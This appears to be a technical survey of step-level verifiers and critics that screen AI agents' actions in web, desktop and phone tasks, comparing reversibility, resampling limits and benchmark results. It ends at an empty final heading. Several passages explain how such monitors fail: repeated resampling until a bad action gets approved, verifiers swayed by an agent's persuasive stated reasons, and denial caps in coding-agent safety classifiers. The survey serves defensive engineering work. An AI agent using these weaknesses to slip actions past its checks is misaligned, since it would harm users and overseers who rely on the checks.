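# Step-level verifiers for tool-using agents in environments that cannot be rewound

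## Step verifiers, resampling and the need to rewind

A step verifier is a model or procedure that judges an AI agent's actions one at a time, so that a better action can replace a poor one before the task fails. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, passing it to software that carries it out, and reading the result. Agents write code, fill in web forms and handle customer requests. These tasks take many steps, and errors accumulate. If an agent makes 80% of its decisions correctly, its probability of completing T decisions without a mistake may be as low as 0.8 to the power T, or about 11% for ten decisions (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025, *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*).

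Step verifiers grew out of research on mathematical reasoning, where a program can delete a bad line and generate another. Agents act on things outside their own text, and some of their actions are permanent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify almost a million tool calls (requests by a model to run some function) from customers' traffic. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is a model's estimate, and some of the calls may have been simulations, but it suggests that most of an agent's steps can be undone.

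### The agent loop

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, keeps an online shop's records in a database that the agent can read or change only through tool calls. Suppose a customer writes that she has moved house and that her last parcel arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, changes the address, issues a refund and sends an email to confirm. The lookup only reads data, but the other three are state-changing actions, which means they alter the environment (everything outside the model that its actions can affect).

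The agent never sees the environment's full state, only the history h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) of every observation o and action a so far, beginning with the customer's request. The model uses this history to sample a candidate action, which is a proposed action that has not yet been executed. When software executes the action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent reads a new observation. A step is an action and the observation that follows it.

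A step verifier is a function V(h, a) of the history and a single action. It may return a number, a label or a comment. In *CAST* (2026), the verifier also receives the rules of the domain and returns a yes-or-no label with a written reason. The label is "yes" only if the action relies on no invented information, breaks no rule and uses the right tool. A critic is a step verifier that gives a verdict, usually with reasons the agent can read.

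Many verifiers for agents judge whole runs rather than individual steps. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines its verifier as a function of the goal and the whole trajectory, which is the complete record of a run. It can detect that an agent bought a warranty nobody had asked for, but only after the shop has been paid. Such a verifier is useful for grading and training agents, whereas a step verifier has to give its verdict while the task is still running.

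### Where process reward models come from

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a model to grade solutions to school arithmetic problems. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on the intermediate steps, which the DeepMind team collected by asking people to mark the first major mistake in each solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if it made it impossible to reach the right solution "without undoing that step".

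The outcome model and the process model did about equally well at picking solutions with the right final answer, with error rates of 14.8% and 14.1%. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI got a clearer result in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a stronger generator, harder problems and far more labels (800,000 on 75,000 solutions). They tested their process model by best-of-N selection: sample N solutions, multiply the model's probabilities that each step is correct, and keep the solution with the highest product. This solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. The process model beat the outcome model at every N, and its lead grew with N.

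Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions per problem. Discarding all but one of them used computing time but changed nothing else in the world. This is because, as Uesato and colleagues set up the problem, each reasoning step is an action and the observation is all the text so far. The text is the whole state, so deleting the last line restores the previous state exactly.

An agent's history is text, so a program can easily cut it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) observe in *Revisable by Design* that software can always roll back this part of an agent's state, its context and beliefs, but can only partly roll back the changes the agent has made to the world.

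Agent actions are also harder to score than lines of algebra, which are right or wrong in themselves. It is often unclear, for example, whether an agent was correct to open the customer's profile before the order. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that PRMs for agents therefore have to estimate an action's worth from how runs end. Zainullina and colleagues trained their critic this way, on 80,000 successful and failed attempts at software problems. Its score for an action estimates the expected final reward, where the reward is 1 if the problem is solved and 0 otherwise.

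### Resetting, restoring and undoing

An environment is rewindable if someone can restore it to any earlier state on request. Two other properties are easy to mistake for this one.

The first is that the environment can go back to its start. A test copy of the shop can begin every run with the same database, and a coding agent can begin every run in a fresh container (an isolated software environment). To return to a later point, the agent's software has to replay the actions that led there. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, using self-hosted copies of shopping, forum and other sites, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed. Replay works less well for coding agents. Zainullina and colleagues note that it repeats every slow compilation and test. The result can also depend on the clock, process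 scheduling and outside systems, so the same actions may lead to a different state. They call an environment non-serializable if its state can't be saved at an arbitrary step and loaded again. A snapshot, a saved copy of the state, would avoid replay, but taking reliable snapshots of a running container is a separate engineering problem.

The other property is whether a particular action can be cancelled by a further one. The agent can change an address back without any snapshot by writing the old one into the record. But restoring a shop from even a perfect snapshot cannot unsend an email, because the email is an external effect, a change outside the system that the snapshot covers.

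| Action | What restoring the shop's database does | What a further action can do |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Nothing, since the lookup changed nothing | Nothing needed |
| Change the address | Brings back the old address | Write the old address back, if the parcel has not left |
| Issue a refund | Removes the shop's record of it, while the customer keeps the money | Ask the customer to pay again |
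| Send an email | Nothing to the copy in the customer's inbox | Send a correction |

An action is reversible if its effect can be fully undone, compensable if someone can make up for its effect with further effort or expense, and irreversible if neither is possible. Zhai and colleagues give a sent email as an example of a compensable action, since a correction can follow it, while Anthropic's researchers counted an email to a customer as irreversible. Either classification can be right, depending on what went wrong. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date, but it doesn't help a customer whose home address was sent to a stranger.

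Restoring a database after a refund is arguably worse than leaving it alone, since the shop then has no record of money it has paid out. An agent's own history can lose track of the refund in the same way. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) describes agents that organise their history as a tree and return to earlier branches. On a shopping site with a back button, the page and the history move back together. In a database task with no such button, the software moves only the agent's place in the history and hides the abandoned branch to keep the agent's context clean. An agent that left a branch containing a refund would no longer see the refund, and might well issue another.

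### Four responses to a low score

Suppose the verifier gives the proposed refund a low score because the amount covers the whole order and only one item was broken. The simplest response is resampling, or drawing another candidate from the same history. This requires an agent whose proposals vary and a verifier that can judge an action before it is executed. Resampling doesn't change the environment, so nothing has to be rewound. Best-of-N selection can also be applied to single actions, by drawing N candidates, scoring them all and executing only the best. Zainullina and colleagues used this method for a coding agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-72B. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, it raised the success rate from 16.2% to 26.8%.

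The paper also tested having the agent finish several complete runs and the critic choose among the results. Choosing from ten runs solved 31.3% of tasks, and combining the two methods solved 41.7%. But each complete run needs a fresh container. In the customer-service task, ten runs would send ten emails and possibly issue ten refunds before the critic chose one.

Backtracking means returning to an earlier state of the environment and continuing from there. Koh and colleagues' agent tried several actions on the live test site, scored the resulting pages with a multimodal language model, and went back to whichever earlier state looked most promising. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate rose from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, two collections of web tasks. Of the four responses, only backtracking requires an environment that can be rewound, or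 at least one where a reset and replay can approximately restore an earlier state. Koh and colleagues say that a real deployment would have to keep destructive actions, such as placing an order, out of the search.

The agent can still receive a warning after the refund has gone out. In forward correction, the executed action stays in place and the critic's advice is added to the history before the next step. This requires no rewinding, but it works only if the situation is still worth saving and the agent makes good use of criticism. Zainullina and colleagues see this as normal in software work, where changes accumulate and engineers repair mistakes as they go.

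The agent can also stop and ask, if a person is available who knows enough to answer. The *τ-bench* rules for retail, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), require the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges any order. Declining to answer helped even in arithmetic, where mistakes did no harm. Uesato and colleagues cut final-answer errors from 12.7% to 2.7% by letting the system abstain on 30% of the questions.

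People are imperfect verifiers too, and they tire. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission prompts. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. But their refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which is a good reason to ask people for approval only rarely.

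### Before the action or after it

A check before execution computes V(h, a). A check after execution also has the observation that the action produced. For example, the call that changes the customer's address may look correct, with the right order number and street, but return a message that the parcel left the warehouse an hour ago. A check before execution could not have detected this unless the history already contained that information.

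Some errors are visible before the agent acts, and *Prefix Executability* (2026) gives a checklist for rejecting plans that contain them. The verifier checks whether each tool exists and has the arguments it needs, whether every value comes from the request or an earlier step, and whether the plan meets each tool's preconditions. For example, a refund to an order number that appears nowhere in the history would fail the second check. The paper states that the checklist does not replace checking what happened after execution. A developer can also add a world model, which predicts what the environment would look like after the action. The verifier can use this prediction in place of the missing observation, but its verdict is then only as reliable as the prediction.

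A check after execution can examine the action's result, which the earlier check can only predict, but it comes too late to prevent the action. It is most useful when it is unclear whether an action worked at all, such as when the refund call times out. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) pairs each tool with a read-only check of whether the intended effect is now in place, which may return true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is included because some systems take a while to show a change. If an overly strict check reports failure while the payment is still on its way, the agent tries again and the customer may be refunded twice.

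When a verifier should check a step depends on the action. It can check a lookup after it runs, because a lookup changes nothing. If it checks a refund or an email afterwards, any mistake can only be repaired. To prevent the mistake, the verifier has to judge the action before it runs, without seeing the result.

### Retrying with an imperfect verifier

Resampling can reduce the share of bad actions even when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose that one proposal in five is bad, and that the verifier passes 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. The agent draws proposals until one passes, then executes it. Of all proposals, 72% are good and pass (0.8 × 0.9), and 4% are bad and pass (0.2 × 0.2). Bad actions therefore make up 4/76, or about 5.3%, of those executed, down from 20% without a verifier. The agent draws only about 1.3 proposals per action on average (1/0.76). Over ten steps,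 the chance of executing no bad actions rises from 11% to 58%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the general formula. If a is the probability that a proposal is both good and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted at all, then N tries end in a good result with probability (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). As N grows, the last factor approaches 1, so the probability of a good result approaches a limit of a/s. Here that limit is 0.72/0.76, or 94.7%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had made the same point about programs that pass incomplete tests, where no number of retries lowers the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

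The formula assumes that proposals are independent and equally likely to be correct, but real proposals often share errors. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Verifiers also share errors. On a related test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. These results are for complete answers to mathematics problems, so the numbers do not carry over directly to agents, but an agent's proposals can share errors in the same way. If the customer has two orders and the agent confused them early in the conversation, every refund it proposes will be for the wrong one.

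If the verifier stays the same but every proposal is good in four states out of five and every proposal is bad in the fifth, one proposal in five is still bad on average.

| Proposals allowed before the agent must stop | Bad states that end in a bad action | All states that end in a bad action | Good states in which the agent stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 7.2% | 1% |
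| 3 | 49% | 9.8% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 89% | 17.9% | almost none |
| No limit | 100% | 20% | none |

With unlimited retries, the overall rate of bad actions returns to 20%, the same as without the verifier. In a bad state, the agent keeps proposing actions until the verifier accepts a bad one, after five attempts on average. With a cap of three attempts, the verifier still accepts a bad action in 49% of bad states.

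A rejection is also evidence that the agent is in a bad state. The probability of a bad state rises from 20% to 67% after one rejection and to 94% after two. Approvals after a rejection are therefore less reliable, and a system that treats all approvals alike ignores this evidence. A proposal that passes at the first attempt is bad 5% of the time, compared with 31% at the second attempt and 78% at the third.

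The table assumes that the verifier judges each bad proposal independently. If the agent repeats the same refund word for word and the verifier always scores it the same way, only 20% of the bad states end in a bad action, and in the other 80% the loop never ends.

Either way, resampling needs a limit on retries and a fallback for when the agent reaches it. The right limit depends on how much harm a bad action does. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to wrong programs that passed the tests and found that the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computing was free. It could be zero for a weak model when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a right one.

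Two widely used coding agents limit repeated denials. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks tool calls before they run, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, approval returns to the user. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate reviewer for actions that would cross the boundary of its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a denied agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask, and the turn ends after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. Both checks look for dangerous actions, so either could let through a refund to the wrong order.

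## Scoring a web action before it is taken: Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter

A verifier can catch a refund to the wrong order only if it judges whether the action advances the customer's task. A web agent, which operates websites through a browser, needs that judgement before each click because the site may act on the click immediately. In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained what they believe was the first process reward model for web agents. They score steps rather than whole runs because an agent that makes eight attempts to book a flight may end up with non-refundable tickets.

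### From a checklist to a score

Web-Shepherd first turns the user's instruction into a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five. The subgoals are deliberately coarse. For example, setting two filters on a product list counts as one subgoal, so the agent can set them in either order.

At each step, Web-Shepherd reads the instruction, the history, the current page and one candidate action with the agent's stated reason for it. It receives the page as an accessibility tree, a text listing of the page's buttons, links and fields. It writes a paragraph of feedback and then labels every item on the checklist. "Yes" means that this action or an earlier one completes the item, "In Progress" means meaningful partial progress, and "No" covers everything else, including unclear cases.

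The score uses the model's probabilities for these labels. For a checklist of L items it is

V(h, a) = (1/L) Σᵢ [P(item i is "Yes") + ½ P(item i is "In Progress")],

averaged over five sampled assessments. Suppose that the task is to change the address on an order, and that the items are to open the order, open the address form, enter the new address and save it. The order is already open. A click on "Edit address" might earn 0.98, 0.87, 0.15 and 0 on the four items, for a score of 0.50. A click on "Contact us" might earn 0.98, 0.10, 0.02 and 0, for a score of 0.28, so the agent clicks on "Edit address".

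Using probabilities, the larger version of Web-Shepherd (8 billion parameters) ranked the right action first at every step in 63.7% of tasks on Kim and colleagues' own benchmark. It did so in only 14.8% of tasks when it used one set of plain labels, probably because plain labels leave many candidates tied.

The formula measures only progress. It has no term for damage or for whether the agent can undo the action, so a click that completes an item and also changes the address on every other open order would lose no points.

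For the training data, annotators wrote tasks for 50 websites and carried them out in a browser. Reviewers discarded 15% of these demonstrations, leaving 851, and GPT-4o wrote a checklist for each. To get wrong actions, the team sampled alternatives from several models and used rules to remove those that might also work, such as clicking on a search box before typing in it. The remaining 30,960 alternatives were used as rejected actions, alongside 9,473 demonstrated ones.

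The benchmark, WebRewardBench, has 776 steps, each with one demonstrated action and four wrong ones. On the 69 steps from WebArena, Web-Shepherd ranked the right action first 95.7% of the time, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4o. Both models had a reference checklist, which a verifier in real use would lack. When Web-Shepherd generated its own checklist, its accuracy on WebArena fell only slightly, to 94.2%. But on websites from unfamiliar domains, the share of tasks in which it ranked the right action first at every step fell from 61.2% to 43.8%.

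### Choosing and revising actions in a live run

In guided search, the verifier chooses each action while the agent works. Kim and colleagues sampled 20 proposals at every step, kept the five most frequent actions and executed the one with the highest score. Zainullina and colleagues used the same best-of-N selection over single actions for a coding agent. The web agent never backtracks to undo a wrong click.

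The Web-Shepherd paper tested the verifier on WebArena-Lite, 165 WebArena tasks on copies of a shop, the shop's management pages, a forum, a map and GitLab, a site for managing code. Web-Shepherd raised the number of completed tasks from 39 to 57 (23.6% to 34.5%) with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, and from 52 to 65 (31.5% to 39.4%) with GPT-4o. Its smaller version cost about a tenth as much to run as using GPT-4o-mini to score the actions.

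Using GPT-4o-mini, a weaker verifier, to score GPT-4o's actions lowered the success rate from 31.5% to 26.7%. Web-Shepherd also lowered the number of GitLab tasks GPT-4o completed, from 18 to 15.

Kim and colleagues also let the agent revise its action. If a proposed action scored lower than the previous step had, the agent received Web-Shepherd's feedback and labels, without the score, and wrote a new version. It could revise up to twice, as long as the score kept rising, and then executed the version with the highest score. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.9%. That is seven more of the 165 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing among five candidates had added 18. Earlier work had found that step-by-step feedback from a model did not help web agents and could make them worse.

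### Reasons before a preference

In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score is a coarse signal with little connection to what is on the page, and that a checklist can fail when a site has an unexpected layout and can reward actions that only look right. In one of their examples, an agent has to find the merge request (a proposed code change) behind a broken link, and thank its author or send a reminder. Web-Shepherd favored opening one of the merge requests on the page, which satisfied the checklist item "Review Merge Request Content", although the agent had no evidence that it was the right one. On a real site, the agent might then have messaged the wrong person. WebArbiter favored searching first.

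WebArbiter compares two candidates at a time. It describes the current state, writes weighted criteria for the decision, and uses them to choose the better candidate. In the merge request example, 60% of the weight went to whether the action was valid, 25% to whether it helped find the right request, and 15% to the agent's reasoning. Choosing among five candidates takes a knockout tournament of four comparisons.

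WebArbiter only compares candidate actions, so it always picks one and doesn't indicate when all of them are bad. This matters when the agent has to execute one of them. With Web-Shepherd, a developer could set a minimum score and have the agent stop when no candidate reaches it.

WebArbiter is trained on Web-Shepherd's data in two stages. First, an open model learns to imitate a teacher model's written comparisons of about 10,000 pairs of actions. The model then trains on the remaining pairs with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where the reward depends on whether its final verdict is right. This second stage can correct errors the model copied from its teacher.

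The first stage was essential on unfamiliar sites. Zhang and colleagues tested each variant on their benchmark, WebPRMBench, where a verifier has to prefer one right action to each of four wrong ones. With reinforcement learning alone, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on steps from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks whose sites supplied the training data. On WebArena it scored 35.8%, down from 42.8% before any training. With both stages it scored 68.7% on WebArena, but only 41.5% if the comparisons it learned to imitate left out the criteria.

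### Overlap between training and test sites

WebPRMBench has 1,150 steps from Mind2Web, WebArena, AssistantBench (research tasks on the open web) and WorkArena (office tasks in business software). The correct actions come from successful runs that human annotators checked, removing any detours. Averaged over the four parts, WebArbiter-7B scored 74.6%, 9.1 points more than GPT-5. Web-Shepherd scored 43.3%.

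Most of WebArbiter's lead over GPT-5 comes from Mind2Web, where it is ahead by about 27 points. On the other three parts, WebArbiter averages 69.6% and GPT-5 averages 66.5%, though GPT-5 leads on WebArena, 71.6% to 68.7%. The headline figure therefore overstates WebArbiter's advantage on new sites, but a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matches GPT-5 is still useful because a verifier has to run several times at every step.

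Web-Shepherd depends even more on Mind2Web. Its score falls from 73.7% there to 43.9% on WebArena and 25.5% on WorkArena, where a random ranking would get 20%. The WebArena score is hard to reconcile with the 95.7% that Kim and colleagues reported for WebArena steps. The reference checklist explains little of the gap, because Web-Shepherd scored 94.2% without it. The two benchmarks use different steps and wrong actions, and the teams may also have run the model differently.

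Guided search on WebArena-Lite avoids the overlap because the training demonstrations came from other sites. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the best-of-five search there, WebArbiter raised the success rate from 23.5% to 40.5% with GPT-4o-mini and from 31.9% to 47.0% with GPT-4o. In the abstract, WebArbiter's lead over Web-Shepherd is up to 7.2 points, but in the results table it is 6.2 points with GPT-4o-mini and 6.4 with GPT-4o.

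The comparison is also slightly uneven because Zhang and colleagues copied the results for Web-Shepherd and for unguided agents from the earlier paper. Those percentages are consistent with a total of 165 tasks, while WebArbiter's are consistent with only 155. If all ten missing tasks counted as failures, WebArbiter would have completed 63 of 165 tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 72 with GPT-4o, against Web-Shepherd's 57 and 65. It would still lead, but by only about four percentage points.

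### Harder wrong answers

A verifier can also do well in training by learning to spot obviously wrong actions. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FROM TRAJECTORIES TO GROUNDED PREFERENCES*, examined WebArbiter's training pairs and found that only 24% compared two actions of the same type on elements that were on the page. In many of the others, the wrong action named an element that did not exist, or typed text where the right action was a click. A verifier can reject such actions without understanding the task. The team also checked 100 pairs by hand and found 30 in which the supposedly wrong action was a valid alternative.

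Their method, SurfPRM, uses the same demonstrations to build a graph of interaction elements for each website. Its nodes are mainly buttons, links and fields. Its edges connect elements when one contains the other or when people used them one after the other. A program uses the graph to choose wrong actions that are plausible but lead elsewhere, such as opening the page for the 1984 film *Dune* when the task concerns the 2021 film. A GPT-5.6 model then checks the pairs and writes the training comparisons, at a total cost of about $335. The share of pairs with two real elements and the same type of action rose to 75%, and the number of mislabelled pairs in a sample of 100 fell to 12.

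Some of the new wrong actions come too early, such as pressing a search button before typing anything. Pressing a button too early is among the most serious mistakes when the button submits a payment, but only 304 of the 9,821 pairs in the data contain a premature action.

Peng and colleagues also removed the agent's stated reasons from the verifier's input, so that it could not rely on how convincing they sounded. In one example of this problem, an agent proposed to click "Set status" but gave the ID of a different element. WebArbiter accepted the ID as correct and preferred the action because its stated purpose matched the task. On a page with a refund button beside every order, the same mistake would refund the wrong order.

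### Benchmark accuracy and completed tasks

The table shows Peng and colleagues' results for guided search on WebArena-Lite and includes the fully trained WebArbiter-7B, which their table omits. The second column shows each verifier's accuracy on the WebArena part of WebPRMBench, which uses the same kinds of site as WebArena-Lite.

| Verifier | Right action preferred to all four wrong ones | Tasks completed with GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed with GPT-4o |
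|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 43.9% | 34.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with 10,000 WebArbiter pairs | 68.2% | 32.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with SurfPRM pairs | 70.7% | 36.3% | 46.1% |
| WebArbiter-7B, both training stages | 68.7% | 40.5% | 47.0% |

Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent completes. The Qwen model with WebArbiter's pairs beats Web-Shepherd by 24 points on the benchmark, yet agents using it complete slightly fewer tasks. It is within a point of the full WebArbiter on the benchmark, but about eight points behind in completed tasks. Chance explains some of this, since the standard error of a success rate near 40% on 165 tasks is almost four points. But a 24-point gain in accuracy should have produced a visible improvement if the benchmark measured what helps agents complete tasks.

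One likely reason is that the benchmark's steps come from short, successful runs, and its wrong actions are clearly wrong. In real use, an agent also reaches pages it should never have opened, and its five candidate actions may all be reasonable or all be bad.

A verifier's errors also cluster in difficult states. On WorkArena, WebArbiter-7B picks the right action over a wrong one in 82% of comparisons. If its errors were independent, it would get all four comparisons right in about 45% of states, but it does so in 70%. In the other 30%, it gets about three in five comparisons wrong, so drawing more candidates in those states is unlikely to help much.

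### What the page leaves out

Neither verifier requires rewinding, so a developer could use either on a live website. *WebOperator* (2025), by contrast, uses a similar score in a tree search that returns to earlier pages. However, the guided-search experiments ran on copies of websites that software can reset, so no actions were permanent. A run counted as a success if the final state met the task's conditions, so an unnecessary message along the way might not have counted against the agent.

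The verifier also has no access to the server's state, so it might approve a second click on "Place order" if the page fails to reload after the first. Kim and colleagues report that Web-Shepherd's most common errors included misjudging the effects of actions and failing to account for earlier actions, which led the agent to repeat them.

Even a preference for caution is unreliable without this information. In one task, an agent checking its to-do list on GitLab could either click the link or hover over it. WebArbiter gave 40% of the weight to "Correctness & safety" and chose to hover, because a click might cause unnecessary navigation. Hovering did nothing, and the accessibility tree could not have shown this in advance. The mistake wasted only one step, but the same missing information could make a click with permanent effects look harmless.

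All the guided agents are also old. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and Peng and colleagues still used them in September 2026, though they checked their training data with a much newer model. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes for a verifier to catch, but may also offer it better alternatives to choose from. The results for these two agents don't show which effect is larger, because Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter added more points to GPT-4o-mini's success rate, while SurfPRM added more to GPT-4o's.

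## Critics for screen-operating agents, before and after the action: OS-Oracle and VisCritic

Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter read a page as text, in which every button has an ID. Many agents for phones and desktop computers see only a screenshot, and click by giving pixel coordinates. A critic for such an agent has to judge whether the agent intends the right action, whether the coordinates are on the right target, and whether the interface responded. It can check the intention and the target before the click, but it needs the next screen to check the response.

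### What can go wrong with a click

A proposed click usually pairs a sentence stating the intention, such as "click the Back button", with coordinates that may not match it. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, argue that earlier critics rely on the sentence and so approve clicks that land somewhere else. Their critic, HiViG, receives a screenshot with a red X at the proposed position. During training, they hid the sentence in 30% of the examples so that the model had to use the X. Removing the X lowered the agent's success rate on web tasks from 25.3% to 20.8%, and training without hiding any sentences lowered its success rate on phone tasks from 51.5% to 47.1%.

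In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues describe agents that assume every action worked, even though a slow network or a system interruption can make an accurate click fail.

Both problems are common. For *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled the original mistake in failed desktop runs. Of the 518 labels, 105 were for clicks or drags that missed their target, 64 for choosing the wrong button or menu item, and 68 for actions that changed nothing.

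### GUI-Critic-R1

In *Look Before You Leap*, Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained what they believe was the first critic to diagnose screen operations before they happen. They chose to check early because a mistaken payment takes extra steps to refund, and a deleted file may be permanently lost. In one example, an agent that should rename an audio recording proposes to press the delete button.

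GUI-Critic-R1 describes the current screen, predicts the most likely result of the action and explains whether that result serves the instruction. It then labels the action correct or incorrect and suggests a better one if needed. It was trained on about 11,000 labelled actions, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. A correct verdict accounted for 80% of the reward, and the rest was for using the right format and making a suggestion that matched the demonstrated action.

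On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on an emulated phone, the critic raised an agent's success rate from 22.4% to 27.6%, a gain of six tasks. It was less useful in unfamiliar apps, where it judged 58.8% of actions correctly, compared with 57.0% for the same model before training.

### OS-Oracle's manufactured mistakes

In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) attribute GUI-Critic-R1's weak results to too little data from too few kinds of device. Examples of wrong actions are particularly scarce, because human demonstrations contain almost none and it is hard to tell which step made a run fail. The team therefore wrote programs that turn correct steps into four kinds of mistake.

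| Mistake | How a program creates it |
|---|---|
| Failed operation | Types before clicking on the text field, repeats a click, or scrolls when the page has reached its end |
| Poor recovery | Inserts an unexpected screen from a similar run and labels every action except "back" as wrong |
| Mistimed ending | Ends the task too early, or continues after it is complete |
| Wrong element | Moves the click to another button or field on the screen |

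GPT-4o wrote a reason for each label, and the team discarded examples where GPT-4o's verdict disagreed with the label. This left 162,760 correct and 150,667 incorrect actions, 58% of them on phones, 23% on desktops and 19% on the web. Manufactured mistakes were better training material than mistakes GPT-4o had picked out of real runs. With 100,000 examples in each training mixture, the critic trained on manufactured mistakes reached 60.0% accuracy and the other reached 55.4%, below the untrained model's 58.3%.

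None of the four kinds of mistake involves damage. The rule about "back" even treats leaving an unexpected screen as enough to recover. If the agent has just deleted a file, pressing "back" doesn't restore it.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, first learned to imitate the written reasons and yes-or-no verdicts. It then generated 16 answers to each example, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. This second stage made the verdicts more accurate, but some contradicted the reasons given for them. In one case, the model generated a reason that described pressing "Get started" as a mistake, then approved the click.

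The team therefore based 5% of the reward on consistency. A program counts approving and disapproving words in the reason, and another model decides when the count is tied. With this change, consistency rose from 90.5% to 99.6%, while accuracy fell from 66.1% to 65.3%. This is probably a good trade, since an agent that reads a contradictory critique doesn't know what to change.

### Critics with the same accuracy

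Wu and colleagues built OS-Critic Bench to test critics on 738 actions proposed by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Human experts judged each action by whether it advanced the task, even if it differed from the original demonstration. According to the supplement to *OS-Oracle*, half of the actions are correct.

OS-Oracle-7B and GPT-5 both judged about 68% of the actions correctly, but they made different errors. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of correct actions a critic approves with the share of its approvals that are right. Given an even split between correct and incorrect actions, the last two columns below can be calculated from accuracy and F1, assuming F1 treats correct actions as the positive class.

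| Critic | Accuracy | Correct actions approved | Incorrect actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0% | 86% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 67% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 78% | 46% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 89% | 30% |

OS-Oracle-7B approves half of the bad actions. If one proposal in five is bad and the agent draws new ones until the critic approves, 12.6% of executed actions would be bad with OS-Oracle-7B and 10.3% with GPT-5. GPT-5 would reject a third of the good proposals, compared with 14% for OS-Oracle-7B. OS-Oracle-7B is therefore more convenient for ordinary steps, while GPT-5 is safer for steps that cannot be undone.

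### Agents that cannot use the criticism

Wu and colleagues then used the critics in live runs on AndroidWorld and on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks. When the critic rejected an action, the agent had up to three attempts to write another before execution went ahead. That is acceptable on a test machine, but a real payment should not go through just because the agent ran out of attempts.

| Agent and benchmark | No critic | OS-Oracle-7B | GUI-Critic-R1 | GPT-4o |
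|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld | 29.2% | 31.0% | 24.2% | 28.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidWorld | 31.6% | 33.6% | 31.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | 5.0% | 11.6% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, AndroidWorld | 22.4% | 31.9% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

OS-Oracle-7B added only about two points for UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens, but 6.6 and 9.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger general-purpose model. In its supplement, OS-Oracle attributes the difference to UI-TARS following instructions poorly and so being unable to use the critique. It calls Qwen2.5-VL-72B the stronger agent, but that model is stronger only at acting on feedback, since without a critic it completes fewer tasks than UI-TARS on both benchmarks.

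The lower starting point is also a possible explanation, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the critic more to correct. Measuring how often each agent replaced a rejected action with a correct one could have separated the two explanations.

*GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the supplement's explanation. It also used UI-TARS-1.5-7B on AndroidWorld, but its process reward model only ranked three proposed actions, so the agent never had to understand any criticism. The success rate rose from 32.8% to 37.9%, a larger gain than OS-Oracle-7B achieved with the same agent. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because half of GUI-Shepherd's 52,000 training examples came from AndroidWorld.

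### GUI-Shepherd and longer tasks

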